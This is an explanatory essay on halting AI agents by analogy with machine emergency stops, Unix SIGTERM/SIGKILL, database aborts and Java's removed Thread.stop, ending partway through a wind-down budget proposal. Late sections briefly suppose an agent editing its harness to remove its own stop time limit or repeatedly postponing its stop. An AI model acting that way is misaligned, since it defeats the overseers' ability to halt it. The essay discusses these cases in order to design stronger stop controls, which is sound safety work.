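# Graceful and immediate stops in machines, operating systems and databases as models for halting AI agents

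## What stopping means for a machine, a program, a transaction and an agent

An automated system can stop in two broad ways. An immediate stop ends its activity at once, whatever state the work is in. A graceful stop allows a few more actions so that the system can finish in an orderly way. Engineers had to choose between the two for industrial machines, computer programs and databases long before the choice arose for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by running commands, editing files and sending messages. People now stop agents often. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports that one person using a desktop agent stopped 40 stretches of work by hand, while 320 ran to completion.

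A *stop request* is an instruction from an authorised person or system to end the current task. Whoever issues one usually wants the action to end and whatever it leaves behind to be in order. Switching off a desk lamp achieves both. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, shows that these aims can conflict on an escalator. The emergency button stops the steps at once, which is what a trapped rider needs, but the jolt can injure other riders. For ordinary halts, escalators therefore have a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually. Stopping a chemical plant is harder because the running process controls heat and pressure, and an abrupt halt can cause the very release of gas that the operators were trying to prevent.

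Plant engineers deal with this by naming a *safe state* in advance, a condition in which the stopped system, left alone, causes no further harm. A system's *wind-down* is the limited set of actions it takes after a stop request to reach a safe state. The two aims conflict here because a wind-down requires further action from a system that somebody has just told to stop. Every second of wind-down may add to the damage if that person stopped the system because it was doing damage, but cutting the wind-down short may cause harm if the system was working properly.

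Both aims appear in recent texts on AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", though Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, making whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

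### Three older answers

Stopping a machine means stopping its motion and the actuators, such as motors, that turn power into motion. A bad stop can injure people or ruin the material in the machine. Cutting the power does not end the danger, because heavy parts coast. *Definitions*, from the machine-controls maker Schneider Electric, warns that entering the machine's zone of operation while it coasts risks death or serious injury. Coasting is one kind of *overrun*, which is whatever a system still does between the stop request and actual rest. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2016), which engineers mostly know as IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories: category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on. Universal Robots' *Stop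 Categories* credits that standard for the categories on its robot arms. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* lists the three under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, but the definitions agree.

Stopping a program is safer for bystanders than stopping a machine, but it can harm data. A program that ends without warning may lose unsaved work, leave temporary files behind, or leave the user's terminal in an odd mode. The GNU C Library manual lists these as things a program should tidy up before it ends. Unix-like operating systems stop a program by sending it a *signal*, a short notice to a running program. SIGTERM requests that the program end, and the program can handle the request in its own way or ignore it. SIGKILL ends the program by force. Unix programmers developed these conventions, and the POSIX standard, first published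 by the IEEE in 1988, adopted them for Unix-like systems in general.

In a database, a *transaction* is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If a bank transfer stopped after the money had left one account and before it reached the other, the records would be false. To stop a transaction, the database therefore performs an *abort*, which removes every change the transaction had made. A single operation both stops the work and leaves the records in order. Database researchers, not a safety body, worked out this rule in the 1970s and 1980s, and the SQL standard turned it into the commands COMMIT and ROLLBACK.

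The abort is probably the most attractive of the three answers for anyone worried about agents, but it depends on controlling every change and hiding unfinished ones from everyone else. A database can do this inside a transaction, but an agent seldom can. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that an agent's effects on the outside world generally cannot be rolled back, and that other people may see and react to them before the agent's task is over.

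### The agent loop and the moments when a stop can land

A language model on its own only writes text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. A program around the model, the *harness*, sends it the task and the conversation so far. The model's reply may contain a *tool call*, a request for one action such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for its next reply. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the same loop, with the same ending, for robots and coding agents.

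This division of labour matters for stopping. As Perez observes, a model that "sends an email" only produces a request; the program that holds the email account sends it. That program is conventional software, and it can refuse the next tool call or have its password to the account revoked, whatever the model writes. A stop request can interrupt different steps, depending on when in the loop it arrives.

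A stop may arrive while the model is generating text. Little has happened yet in the outside world, so the harness mainly has to discard the unfinished reply. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) gives the example of a user who changes the instructions while a coding agent is still working on its plan, after which buffered text from the old plan must not reach the user. When Joshi stopped one agent at this point, it ended at once. But some harnesses save time by starting harmless tool calls, such as reading a file, before the reply is complete, so a tool may already be running when the stop arrives. A harness may also mistakenly run a half-written tool call from the reply it cut off. If a delete command is cut off before the words that limit it to certain records, running it could delete the other records too.

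An agent seems easiest to stop cleanly between tool calls, when the last result is in and the harness only has to avoid starting the next action. Joshi notes that a harness that checks for a stop only once per round of the loop can still let a tool start after the stop, and that checking before every tool start and every new request to the model prevents this. If a permission request is still on the screen after the stop, a late click on "Allow" can also start the action.

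Stopping an agent during a tool call is much harder, because the harness has handed the work to something else. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command, and the harness immediately recorded that the command had been "aborted before completion". In all three trials, the command kept running until it finished.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, the kits developers use to build harnesses. A small script, with no language model involved, cancelled a run while a tool was working, and a log recorded when the tool's effect occurred. In all six frameworks, Khan found a set-up in which the effect occurred after the caller had seen the cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate worker thread, which the cancellation did not reach. Three of those five stopped cleanly when Khan wrote the tool as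 code that Python's own scheduler can interrupt. Whether cancelling a run also stops its tool can therefore depend on a programming detail that the person cancelling the run cannot see.

One remedy is for the tool itself to check for a stop request. *Nexus* (2026) reports a test of a twelve-stage job in which each stage waited a fifth of a second and wrote one record. The job was cancelled after three records. Jobs that checked for the cancellation before each write stopped there, while jobs without the check wrote all twelve. The method fails if the code never reaches a check, and it cannot interrupt arbitrary code from outside.

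When a tool call reaches beyond the company's own computers, it may be unclear whether its effect has happened. Khan counts an effect as executed at its commit point, after which the tool can no longer reverse it by itself, for example once the mail system has accepted an email or the request has captured a payment. An *in-flight action* is one that the harness has sent but whose outcome it has not yet confirmed, so the action may be on either side of the commit point. Trofimov and Novikov distinguish events in the world from the information the software has about them. A payment either went through or did not, and "unknown" describes only the state of the waiting software.

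Finally, a stop may arrive while background work is running. An agent can start a long job and move on to something else, and the job doesn't need the agent's loop to continue. In 15 of 88 runs, Joshi found processes started by tools still alive one second after the harness had exited. Whether a stop should end such processes is partly a design choice. Joshi holds that it should end those from the current stretch of work and spare background jobs from earlier ones, which makes sense if the user knows about those jobs but less sense if not. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a remote service's confirmation of a cancellation establishes that the service accepted the request or tried to act on it. Work already under way, or handed on to other agents, may still take effect.

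### A billing migration stopped partway

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 1,200 customer accounts from an old billing system to a new one, in 12 batches of 100. For each batch, the agent copies the records to the new system, deletes the originals from the old one and emails the customers. When a stop request arrives, the company's site is in maintenance mode, which keeps customers out until somebody switches it off. A backup job that the agent started is running in the background, and the agent has sent a refund request for one customer to an outside payment company.

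| Part of the job | Condition when the stop arrives |
|---|---|
| Batches 1 to 6 (600 accounts) | In the new system only; 600 emails sent |
| Batch 7 (100 accounts) | In both systems; no emails sent |
| Batches 8 to 12 (500 accounts) | In the old system only |
| Refund request | Sent, no answer yet |
| Backup job | Running |
| Maintenance mode | On |

Batches 8 to 12 are easy to deal with because the agent never touched their records. But the company's customers are now spread over two systems, and the company will have to allow for that in its next round of invoices.

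A gap between tool calls is a poor guide to whether the work is in order. In batch 7, the gap comes after the copying has finished and before the deleting has begun, which is a nearly ideal point for the harness to stop the agent. But 100 customers now exist in both systems, and if both send invoices, those customers pay twice. All the records are in databases that the agent can reach, and no customer has been notified. Someone could therefore delete the originals to finish the move or delete the copies to undo it, but either way at least one more action, a deletion, must follow the stop request.

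The six finished batches also belong on the list of unfinished business if the migration was stopped because it was itself a mistake. The company could copy those 600 records back to the old system, but doing so would make the 600 emails it sent to customers false. It can't recall the emails, and some customers may already have acted on them.

The refund is an in-flight action whose outcome is unknown, and waiting may not reveal it. Trofimov and Novikov contrast this with databases that share a transaction, which resolve any uncertain outcome through a recovery procedure. An outside company's tool follows no such procedure, so the outcome stays uncertain until that company offers some way to check it. Meanwhile, resending the request could refund the customer twice, and assuming it worked could leave the customer without a refund. When Joshi's harness restarts after a crash and finds a tool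 call whose outcome is unknown, it tells the model so and says that the model must check before repeating the action.

Only the backup job is still running. Ending the loop does not end the job, so the system as a whole is in overrun while it runs. But a backup killed halfway may be worthless, and the company might discover this only when it needs the backup.

Maintenance mode is the opposite case, since nothing is happening but the state is still unsafe. Even if the agent did nothing, customers would stay locked out and the harm would grow by the hour. It is unclear whether the agent should be the one to switch the site back on. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of agents, contains an interruption scenario that defines a good wind-down strictly: the agent stops changing things, holds or cancels pending operations, saves a checkpoint, reports, and waits for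 explicit permission to resume. This list does not include reopening the site, so an agent that kept to it would write an accurate report and leave the customers locked out until a person read it. But reopening has its own risk, because 100 customers would be in two systems at once. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. Here, opening the site before anyone has dealt with batch 7 could turn a duplicate record into a duplicate charge.

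## Cutting power at once

The simplest way to stop an automated system is to remove its ability to act, without letting it finish anything first. In a machine, this is a category 0 stop, which immediately cuts power to the actuators. The nearest equivalent for a computer program is SIGKILL. Both are dependable because they work whether or not the machine or program responds. However, neither stops everything, and what remains can be worse for an agent than for an ordinary program.

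### How a category 0 stop works

A switch in the supply cable can cut power to a motor. Many machines already have an electronic drive between the mains and the motor that can also cut the power, through a function called *safe torque off*. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German accident insurers' safety institute, explains the mechanism. The drive converts mains current to direct current, then uses fast electronic switches to produce alternating current at the frequency the motor needs. A microprocessor times the switches with a complicated pattern of pulses. The resulting current creates a rotating magnetic field that turns the motor's shaft.

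Safe torque off keeps the pulses from reaching the switches. In one design, the pulses pass through optocouplers, components that carry a signal as light, and the stop cuts the optocouplers' supply voltage. The microprocessor may keep producing pulses, but they no longer reach the switches, so the motor can't produce turning force.

A harness that refuses every tool call stops an agent in much the same way. According to Werner and colleagues, a stop signal that runs only through the drive's microprocessor gets a low safety rating, and most machines need a second, independent way to shut off the motor. Shut-off paths can also break without anyone noticing, so even where a test would interrupt production, the drive standard requires one at least once a year, or once a day for one of the most demanding designs. A company could copy this by blocking an agent's tool calls in the harness, revoking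 its passwords separately, and testing both on a schedule.

A machine can keep moving after its motor loses power. Schneider Electric describes safe torque off, which removes the motor's turning force, as a way to prevent an unintended start, not as a way to stop a motor. A part that moves horizontally coasts until friction stops it, but a raised load may fall. Designers therefore fit brakes that springs close and electricity holds open, so that they engage when power is lost. Even so, Schneider Electric warns that the drive cuts the motor's power immediately, while the holding brake takes time to engage.

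Wear or oil can also weaken the brake until the load sinks or drops, according to DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), a safety sheet from the German accident insurers. A routine test with a stationary load does not show how well the brake will catch a moving one. DGUV therefore prefers a category 1 stop for vertical axes, in which the motor slows the load and the brake only has to hold it. Whether cutting power is safe depends on the machine, and Werner and colleagues state that their example circuits assume it is.

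For the same reason, an emergency stop button does not always trigger a category 0 stop. The designer chooses between category 0 and category 1 after assessing the machine's risks. In either case, the stop command stays in force until somebody resets the button, and the reset must not restart the machine by itself.

### Calculating the overrun

Since a machine needs time to stop, engineers keep people far enough away that they cannot reach the danger before it ends. ISO 13855, the international standard for placing safeguards, gives the calculation. Its current edition, the third, replaced the 2010 version in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, sets out the formula:

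S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

S is the distance in millimetres between the safeguard and the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from when the safeguard triggers until the danger has ended. D<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far a hand or arm can get past before the safeguard reacts, and Z allows for factors such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with age.

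A light curtain triggers a stop when somebody breaks its beams. Suppose a machine behind one takes 0.40 seconds to stop, its safety controls take 0.05 seconds to react, and the designer adds 0.05 seconds as a tolerance, so T is 0.5 seconds. If the two allowances total 150 mm, then at the standard's walking speed of 1,600 mm per second, S is 1,600 × 0.5 + 150, or 950 mm. The curtain must therefore stand almost a metre from the danger, even though most people would call a half-second stop immediate.

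Two details of the standard apply well to software. According to Pilz, engineers who measure T instead of calculating it use the highest of ten measurements, because a curtain placed using the average would be too close whenever the machine took longer than average to stop. Under ISO 13855, T ends when the risk has fallen as intended, which can happen while parts are still moving. Similarly, an agent that reads one more harmless file after a stop request has overrun, but this matters little.

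For an agent, a rough equivalent is:

overrun = (rate of actions × delay before the stop takes effect) + actions already dispatched

Suppose the agent in the billing migration is emailing a batch of customers when the stop request arrives. Its tool passes five emails a second to the mail system, the stop takes four seconds to reach the tool, and 30 emails are already waiting in the mail system's queue. The overrun is 5 × 4 + 30, or 50 emails. An instant stop would prevent only 20 of them.

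The rate should count effects, not tool calls, because one call may send a hundred emails. The rate is also harder to bound than a person's speed. ISO 13855 can assume that people move at roughly known speeds, except when they run, jump or fall, which it leaves out. An agent's rate depends on its tools, and it can rise during a task if the agent starts background jobs or other agents. Limiting the rate in the harness would make the calculation more trustworthy, provided that those jobs and agents also have to act through the harness.

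For agents, the closest counterpart to standing further away is probably a waiting period between an action and its effect. If the mail system held every message for a minute, a stop that reached the queue within that minute could catch all 30 waiting emails. The drawback is that every email would arrive a minute late, which is trivial for a billing notice but not for a login code.

### What SIGKILL ends and what it leaves behind

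In an operating system, a running program is called a *process*. A process can respond to most signals by running a *handler*, its own code for tidying up. It cannot catch, block or ignore the signal SIGKILL, which makes the kernel, the core of the operating system, end the process without running any more of its code. The GNU manual therefore recommends SIGKILL only as a last resort, after gentler requests have failed.

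The kernel does some of the cleanup itself. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *_Exit(3p)* requires the system to close a process's open files and release its memory, however the process ended. The kernel also releases the locks it was keeping on those files for the process, so another program waiting for one can proceed. But it cleans up only what it has recorded as belonging to the process, and that record doesn't include several kinds of leftovers.

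A program that is stopped suddenly can leave behind a lock file, an ordinary file it created to keep other programs out. The kernel can't distinguish this file from any other, so it stays on the disk, and the program may not start the next time because the file is still there. A sudden stop can also leave half-written files. Programs often collect output in their own memory and pass it to the kernel in blocks, so the earlier blocks may be saved and the last one lost, leaving a list of customers that ends in the middle of a name.

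Child processes, which are programs that the process has started, can also survive. Ending a process does not directly end its children, although some may end as a result, such as some programs attached to a terminal that closes. A special system process adopts those that survive. These orphaned processes can keep copying files or calling outside services with nobody waiting for the results. An operator can make sure the children end too by shutting down the whole container or virtual machine in which they run.

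Some reads and writes may still be under way when a process ends. The POSIX Programmer's Manual allows systems to differ in which of these operations they cancel, but any they don't cancel must finish as though the process had not ended. Debian's *_exit.2* warns that closing files during the exit may cause an unknown delay while pending output finishes.

### Processes that do not die at once

The GNU manual calls it an operating system bug if SIGKILL fails to end a process. On Linux, however, a process can legitimately survive SIGKILL for a while if it is in *uninterruptible sleep*, a state in which the kernel holds a process still because letting it continue would be unsafe. *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes* (2024) gives the example of a disk that reads or writes main memory without going through the processor. Once such a transfer begins, it can't stop until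 the hardware finishes. If the kernel ended the process and gave its memory to another program, the disk could write into that program's data. The kernel therefore keeps the process and its memory until the transfer is over.

A process may also be partway through an operation inside the kernel. When somebody proposed in 2001 that Linux should let SIGKILL end most sleeping processes, the kernel developer Woodhouse (2001) replied on the developers' mailing list that there is often kernel data to keep consistent and locks to release, so a process can't simply abandon the operation. Linux later added a "killable" kind of sleep for cases where ending the process is safe as long as none of the program's own code runs again. SIGKILL can therefore end many processes that look unkillable, but not all of them.

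Many Linux systems use systemd to manage services. If any of a service's processes remain after SIGKILL, systemd marks the service as failed and leaves the next step to a person. Rebooting might clear the processes, but it would interrupt everything else on the machine. Starting a replacement service while the old processes remain might not be safe.

An agent's refund request resembles the disk transfer because something outside the program has taken over the work. But the kernel keeps the process until the transfer ends, while nothing makes a harness wait for a payment company. SIGKILL can end the harness while the refund is still being processed, leaving no program to receive the company's response.

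### The case for always stopping this way

Despite these leftovers, Candea and Fox (2003) argue in *Crash-Only Software* that an abrupt stop, such as SIGKILL, should be the only way to stop an internet service. Nobody can build a system that never crashes, so every program has to be able to recover from a crash anyway. Once it can, a separate procedure for shutting down cleanly mostly adds code and bugs. Recovery code is also unreliable in most programs because it seldom runs and is hard to test. If every start is a recovery, that code runs regularly and its faults are easier to find.

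Candea and Fox also wanted the off switch to be entirely outside the component it stops, as with SIGKILL or turning off the physical or virtual machine. A clean shutdown relies on the program's own code, which may be what has gone wrong.

They supported the argument with reboot times for three systems of the day:

| System | Clean reboot | Crash reboot |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat 8 (Linux) | 104 seconds | 75 seconds |
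| JBoss 3.0 application server | 47 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Windows XP | 61 seconds | 48 seconds |

Crashing was faster every time. Candea and Fox call the comparison "casual" and report that no important data was lost. An orderly shutdown can therefore take longer than the recovery it avoids, but the comparison is not evidence that crashing is safe for a system in the middle of important work. Their prototype is better evidence of the benefit. When faults occurred, it completed 78% more client requests than a version that could not restart its parts individually.

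The design only works if components meet several conditions. A component must keep everything important in dedicated stores, such as databases, that can also survive a crash and recover quickly. It must set a time limit on every exchange with other components, so that one crash doesn't leave the rest waiting. It must hold resources on leases that expire unless it renews them. Each request must carry all the information a restarted component needs to continue, an expiry time, and a note of whether the request is *idempotent*, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Candea and Fox knew of no existing internet system that met all these conditions.

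An agent's loop could be fairly safe to kill without warning. If the harness saves the conversation after every step, a kill loses at most one unfinished reply. *A Microrebootable System*, a later paper by Candea, Fox and other researchers, relies on separating the recovery of a process from the recovery of its data. An agent's process is easier to recover than its data, which may be spread over a dozen systems that belong to other people.

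Candea and Fox limited their proposal in ways that exclude much of what agents do. They had in mind short tasks within one data centre, under one administration, where most requests are safe to repeat. The billing migration is long, involves an outside payment company and includes a refund that should go out only once. The proposal also does not cover components that keep running but produce wrong results. People often stop an agent for this reason, and restarting it from its saved data would bring the wrong results back.

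A crash-only service restarts and retries whatever it was doing. That is appropriate after a fault, but a harness that resumed the migration after a stop request would cancel the stop. The rule for emergency stop buttons is a better model here. The harness would record the stop somewhere that survives a crash, and the agent would remain stopped until an authorised person cleared that record and separately told it to start.

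### Why Java withdrew its forced stop

The programming language Java once had a way to force a *thread* to stop, which its developers eventually removed. A thread is one of several lines of work that run at the same time inside a program and share its memory. Threads use locks to avoid interfering with each other. A thread that is changing a shared record holds the lock until the record is consistent again, and the other threads wait.

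Java's Thread.stop command raised an error in the chosen thread, whatever it was doing, and the thread released all its locks as it shut down. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) explains that other threads could then use data the locks had been protecting, even if it was only half updated. For example, if a thread was stopped after marking a seat as taken but before recording the passenger, other threads could use the incomplete booking. The program gave no warning, and the damage might not show until hours or days later.

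A programmer could in theory have caught the error and repaired the record, but would have had to work out a repair for each point where the error could occur, which was almost anywhere. A second stop could also interrupt the repair.

Java's developers began advising against Thread.stop in 1998. In Java 20 they changed it so that it only produced an error, and OpenJDK's *Release Note* confirms that Java 26 removed it. Programs that still use it will no longer compile. *Java 26* (2026), a programmer's blog post, recommends cooperative cancellation, in which a thread checks for stop requests itself, as the jobs in the Nexus test did. OpenJDK admits that no technique works for every unresponsive thread, but adds that Thread.stop would not have worked either on a waiting thread that ignores an interrupt request.

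### Whether an agent is more like a process or a thread

Killing a process is usually safer than killing a thread because the kernel discards the process's memory, including any half-written records, before another program can use them. A killed thread leaves its half-written records in memory that other threads are still using.

In this comparison, an agent looks more like a thread. Its private memory is mainly the conversation and an unfinished reply, and little is lost if they disappear. The agent changes files, accounts and inboxes, which other people and programs share and which outlive it. Killing the harness erases the private memory, which was never dangerous, but leaves any changes to those shared resources in place.

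One objection is that ordinary processes also change shared files and databases, so agents differ from them only in degree. Another is that Thread.stop could interrupt a thread in the middle of a single change, whereas a harness can wait for the gap between two tool calls. Waiting helps with small changes, but not with a job like batch 7, whose steps make sense only together.

Java's Thread.stop was dangerous largely because it released the thread's locks, which let other threads see half-finished work. An agent often has no lock, so other people can see its half-finished work even while it is running normally, and a stop only leaves the work in that state for longer. Where an agent does have something like a lock, it may stay on after a stop. Maintenance mode on the billing site, for example, stays on after a kill, as a lock file would. If the company made the site reopen whenever the harness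 ended, it would repeat Java's mistake and expose the half-moved batch to customers.

The comparison with a thread is mostly right about the damage, but agents still need a forced stop. Java could give up Thread.stop partly because the operating system can still kill the whole program, including its shared memory. Operators need some equivalent for an agent that ignores a request to stop. The comparison suggests that a forced stop should cover as much of the agent's work as possible. A coding agent that works on its own copy of the files, inside a virtual machine, is much more like a process, because the company can discard the machine and the copy together if the work goes wrong. Discarding them would not undo an email the agent had already sent to a customer.

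### The billing migration after a cut

In the billing migration, the company can cut the agent off in at least three ways. It can send SIGKILL to the harness, shut down the virtual machine the harness runs on, or revoke the agent's passwords and leave the harness running. Suppose the backup job runs on the same virtual machine, and the two billing systems and the website run elsewhere.

| Part of the job | Kill the harness | Shut down the virtual machine | Revoke the passwords |
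|---|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts (all 12 batches) | As they stood when the stop arrived | Same | Same |
| Refund request | May go through; nobody receives the answer | Same | May go through; the answer may still arrive |
| Backup job | Probably continues as an orphan | Ends, perhaps leaving half a backup | Continues until it next needs a password |
| Maintenance mode | On | On | On, and the agent can't switch it off |
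| Unsaved notes on progress | Lost | Lost | Kept |

All three cuts keep the agent from starting batch 8 but leave batch 7 unrepaired. Losing the notes may be the most awkward result of a kill. If the harness had not saved the conversation, and nothing else recorded that batch 7 had reached the new system but not yet left the old one, somebody has to discover this by comparing the two databases. An agent restarted without that knowledge might copy the batch again.

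The company could prepare so that a kill does less damage. The harness could save a record before and after each step. The refund could carry a reference number that lets the payment company recognise a repeat. Maintenance mode could run on a lease, but while any batch might be in two places, the end of the lease should alert a person instead of reopening the site.

Even without these preparations, cutting power at once may be the right choice. Suppose the agent had mixed up the two systems and was deleting the only copies of 50 customers' records every second. During a five-second orderly wind-down, it would delete the records of another 250 customers. That would do far more harm than a locked website, one duplicated batch and an unanswered refund.

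## Stopping under control within a time limit

When an agent is not actively doing damage, letting it wind down for a few more seconds can leave much less to repair, provided that something outside the agent stops it if the wind-down takes too long or goes wrong. Machine builders, plant engineers and operating-system programmers have each developed a version of this method.

### Braking before the power goes

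In a category 1 stop, the drive uses the motor to brake the machine, then removes the power. The motor slows along a *ramp*, a planned decline from its present speed to zero. The joints of a robot arm can then slow in step, which keeps the arm on its programmed path. If the drive removed the power first, each joint would slow at its own rate and the arm could swing into something beside the path.

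ABB's *Product manual* (2018) for a robot controller describes a typical category 1 stop, in which the motors brake the arm and the controller removes their power after about one second. The factory settings use category 1 for protective stops, such as those triggered when a sensor detects a person in the robot's area, and category 0 for the emergency stop button.

Braking also has to dispose of the energy in the moving parts. According to Werner and colleagues, the drive either returns it to the mains or turns it into heat in a resistor. Some drives can use this energy to finish a controlled stop during a power cut, because a slowing motor works as a generator. This only helps if the drive's electronics draw power from the same internal circuit as the motor, since electronics that depend on the mains would lose power and leave the motor to coast.

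### A monitored ramp and a timer

A controlled stop relies on the controller, which may be the part that has failed. The international standard for drives addresses this with a function called *safe stop 1* (SS1), which has two main variants. In SS1-r, a monitor compares the motor's slowing with the ramp and removes the turning force if the two diverge. In SS1-t, a timer removes the turning force after a fixed delay, whatever the motor has done. The standard also defines SS1-d, in which the safety function itself controls the braking, but Werner and colleagues knew of no product that used it in 2019.

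A timer is easy to add from outside the drive. In SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-t (safe stop 1 with time control according to EN 61800-5-2)*, the drive receives an ordinary command to slow down, and a separate device such as a safety relay cuts the turning force after a set time.

The difference between a timer and a ramp monitor matters when the controller misbehaves. Suppose a conveyor belt runs at 2 metres per second and normally stops in one second. A timer would cut the turning force after 1.2 seconds, to leave some margin. A ramp monitor would react once the belt was 0.2 metres per second faster than the ramp allowed, then take another 0.05 seconds to cut the force.

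| Fault in the controller | Timer only | Monitored ramp |
|---|---|---|
| It never starts braking | Force off after 1.2 s; belt has moved 2.4 m and is running at 2 m/s | Force off after 0.15 s; belt has moved 0.3 m and is running at 2 m/s |
| It speeds up as hard as it should brake | Force off after 1.2 s; belt has moved 3.84 m and is running at 4.4 m/s | Force off after 0.1 s; belt has moved 0.21 m and is running at 2.2 m/s |

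With only a timer, the belt in the second case has almost five times its original energy when the force is switched off. Werner and colleagues warn of this possibility, citing a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and can break loose if it becomes unbalanced. They consider a monitored ramp essential there because a faulty controller might accelerate the drum instead of slowing it.

Despite the name "safe stop", neither variant guarantees that the machine will be at rest. The timer guarantees only that the motor will lose its turning force by a certain moment, and the monitor guarantees only that this will happen soon after the motor leaves the ramp. A single fault in the drive's power electronics can disable the braking, and the monitor can then only let the motor coast. Werner and colleagues call this unacceptable where people work close to rollers that could trap them, so such machines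 may also need a mechanical brake.

### Shutting down in a set order

A motor only has to slow down, but a process plant has many connected parts, and the safe way to handle each one depends on the condition of the others. The US Chemical Safety Board's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) describes a planned shutdown in Wisconsin in 2018 that ended in an explosion.

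The refinery was shutting down a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products with a hot powdered catalyst. The catalyst circulates between a reactor, where it meets the oil, and a regenerator, where air burns off the carbon built up on it. Air and oil vapour can explode if they mix, so operators must keep them apart as the flows slow. To do this, they normally fill the reactor with steam at a higher pressure than the equipment on either side. Any leak then carries steam outwards, and neither air nor vapour can cross the reactor. Operators also sweep the equipment downstream with another gas to remove any oxygen that gets through.

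The workers stopped the flow of oil at 5:40 in the morning, according to the CSB's *Factual Investigative Update*, but the refinery never established the steam barrier. Its written procedure wrongly called for a higher pressure in the regenerator than in the reactor. The operators correctly closed a valve between the two, but five years of use had worn it so badly that air flowed through. The air reached equipment full of flammable gas, which exploded at 9:58, more than four hours into the shutdown. The explosion and the fire that followed injured 36 people.

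Many plants have an automatic emergency system. As Perez describes it, when sensors detect that a measurement has crossed a threshold, valves bring the plant to its safe state. Engineers commonly design the system so that a loss of power has the same effect. But the shutdown of a unit like the one in Wisconsin cannot be fully automatic, and most of its safeguards are steps for trained people to follow. The CSB found that nobody had technically reviewed the refinery's procedures for the unit in at least 25 years. Shutdown instructions, like the crash-recovery code that worried Candea and Fox, are seldom used, so mistakes in them can last for decades.

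The steps in the billing migration also have to happen in order. Somebody must deal with batch 7 before the site reopens, and if the agent is to do it, the company can't revoke the agent's database password before then.

### How a program responds to SIGTERM

An operator usually sends SIGTERM with the "kill" command, which sends this gentler signal by default despite its name. The kernel records the signal and, when the target process is next due to run, makes the process run its handler for that signal. If the program has no handler, the kernel normally ends the process. A program can also block SIGTERM, which keeps the signal waiting, or ignore it, so the signal has no effect.

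A handler can interrupt a program at almost any point, even halfway through a change to its own data. Careful programmers therefore often have the handler only set a flag, which the main program checks when its data is consistent. A well-written web server then refuses new connections and finishes the requests it is already handling, dropping any that would take too long. It then saves its data, closes its files and database connections, and exits.

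The GNU manual recommends that a handler end by restoring the signal's default action and sending the signal again. The program then ends as it would have without a handler, so whoever started it can see that a signal stopped it.

Tidying up is not always helpful. A user can send a related signal, SIGQUIT, from the keyboard to end a program and save a copy of its memory for examination. The GNU manual advises against deleting the program's temporary files in this case, because the user may need them to find out what went wrong. Likewise, an agent stopped for behaving strangely should not delete its logs and working files.

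A program that receives SIGTERM cannot tell from the signal why it is being stopped. It gets the same signal when its computer is about to restart for an update as when an operator has noticed it corrupting data, although it should finish its current work in the first case and drop it in the second.

### From SIGTERM to SIGKILL

A program can ignore SIGTERM, so the software that manages programs usually follows it with SIGKILL after a grace period. Docker runs programs in isolated packages called containers, and Kubernetes manages containers across many computers. Both send SIGKILL in this way, as does systemd, but their grace periods differ.

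| Software | Who gets SIGTERM | Default wait before SIGKILL |
|---|---|---|
| Docker (Linux containers) | The container's main process | 10 seconds |
| Kubernetes | The main process of each container | 30 seconds |
| systemd | All of the service's processes | 90 seconds |

Operators can change these periods, and some Linux distributions ship systemd with a shorter one. In Kubernetes, developers can set a command to run before SIGTERM, but its time counts towards the 30 seconds, so a command that takes 25 seconds leaves the program five.

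If the grace period is too short, SIGKILL interrupts the cleanup. A database that needs 40 seconds to write its data to disk cannot finish within Docker's default grace period and will have to repair itself at the next start. A grace period that is too long can let one stuck program delay the restart of a whole computer, and it gives a program that is doing damage more time to continue.

The grace period sometimes achieves nothing. Unlike other processes, the first process in a Linux container ignores SIGTERM unless the program has set up a handler. Without one, the program runs as normal for ten seconds until SIGKILL ends it. Writing a handler is a better remedy than shortening the grace period.

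These grace periods resemble the timer in SS1-t. Nothing checks whether the program is winding down, so it could spend its 30 seconds starting new work. With systemd, a service can extend its own deadline by repeatedly sending a message asking for more time. This is useful for a database with a lot to save, but it would be a poor arrangement for an agent, which could keep postponing its own stop.

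### A wind-down budget for an agent

The motor, the refinery and the container program each have a few things they should do after a stop request. The motor and the program also have a limit, and something outside them acts when they reach it. An agent could similarly have a short list of permitted actions and a limit for completing them, after which the harness withdraws the agent's tools and credentials.

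The agent must not be able to change the part that enforces the time limit. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. An agent that can edit its harness's settings could similarly remove its own limit, perhaps only because the limit got in the way of its task.

A company could set the budget in tool calls, seconds or tokens, which are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A limit on tool calls restricts the number of actions, but a single call may change thousands of records. Under a token limit, the model might use all its tokens on planning and repair nothing. A time limit restricts how long everyone has to wait, but a slow connection to the model could use up the time before the agent does anything. The harness can apply all three limits and end the wind-down when the agent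 reaches any of them.

The greatest number of records an agent can change during its wind-down is:

records changed ≤ tool calls allowed × most records per call

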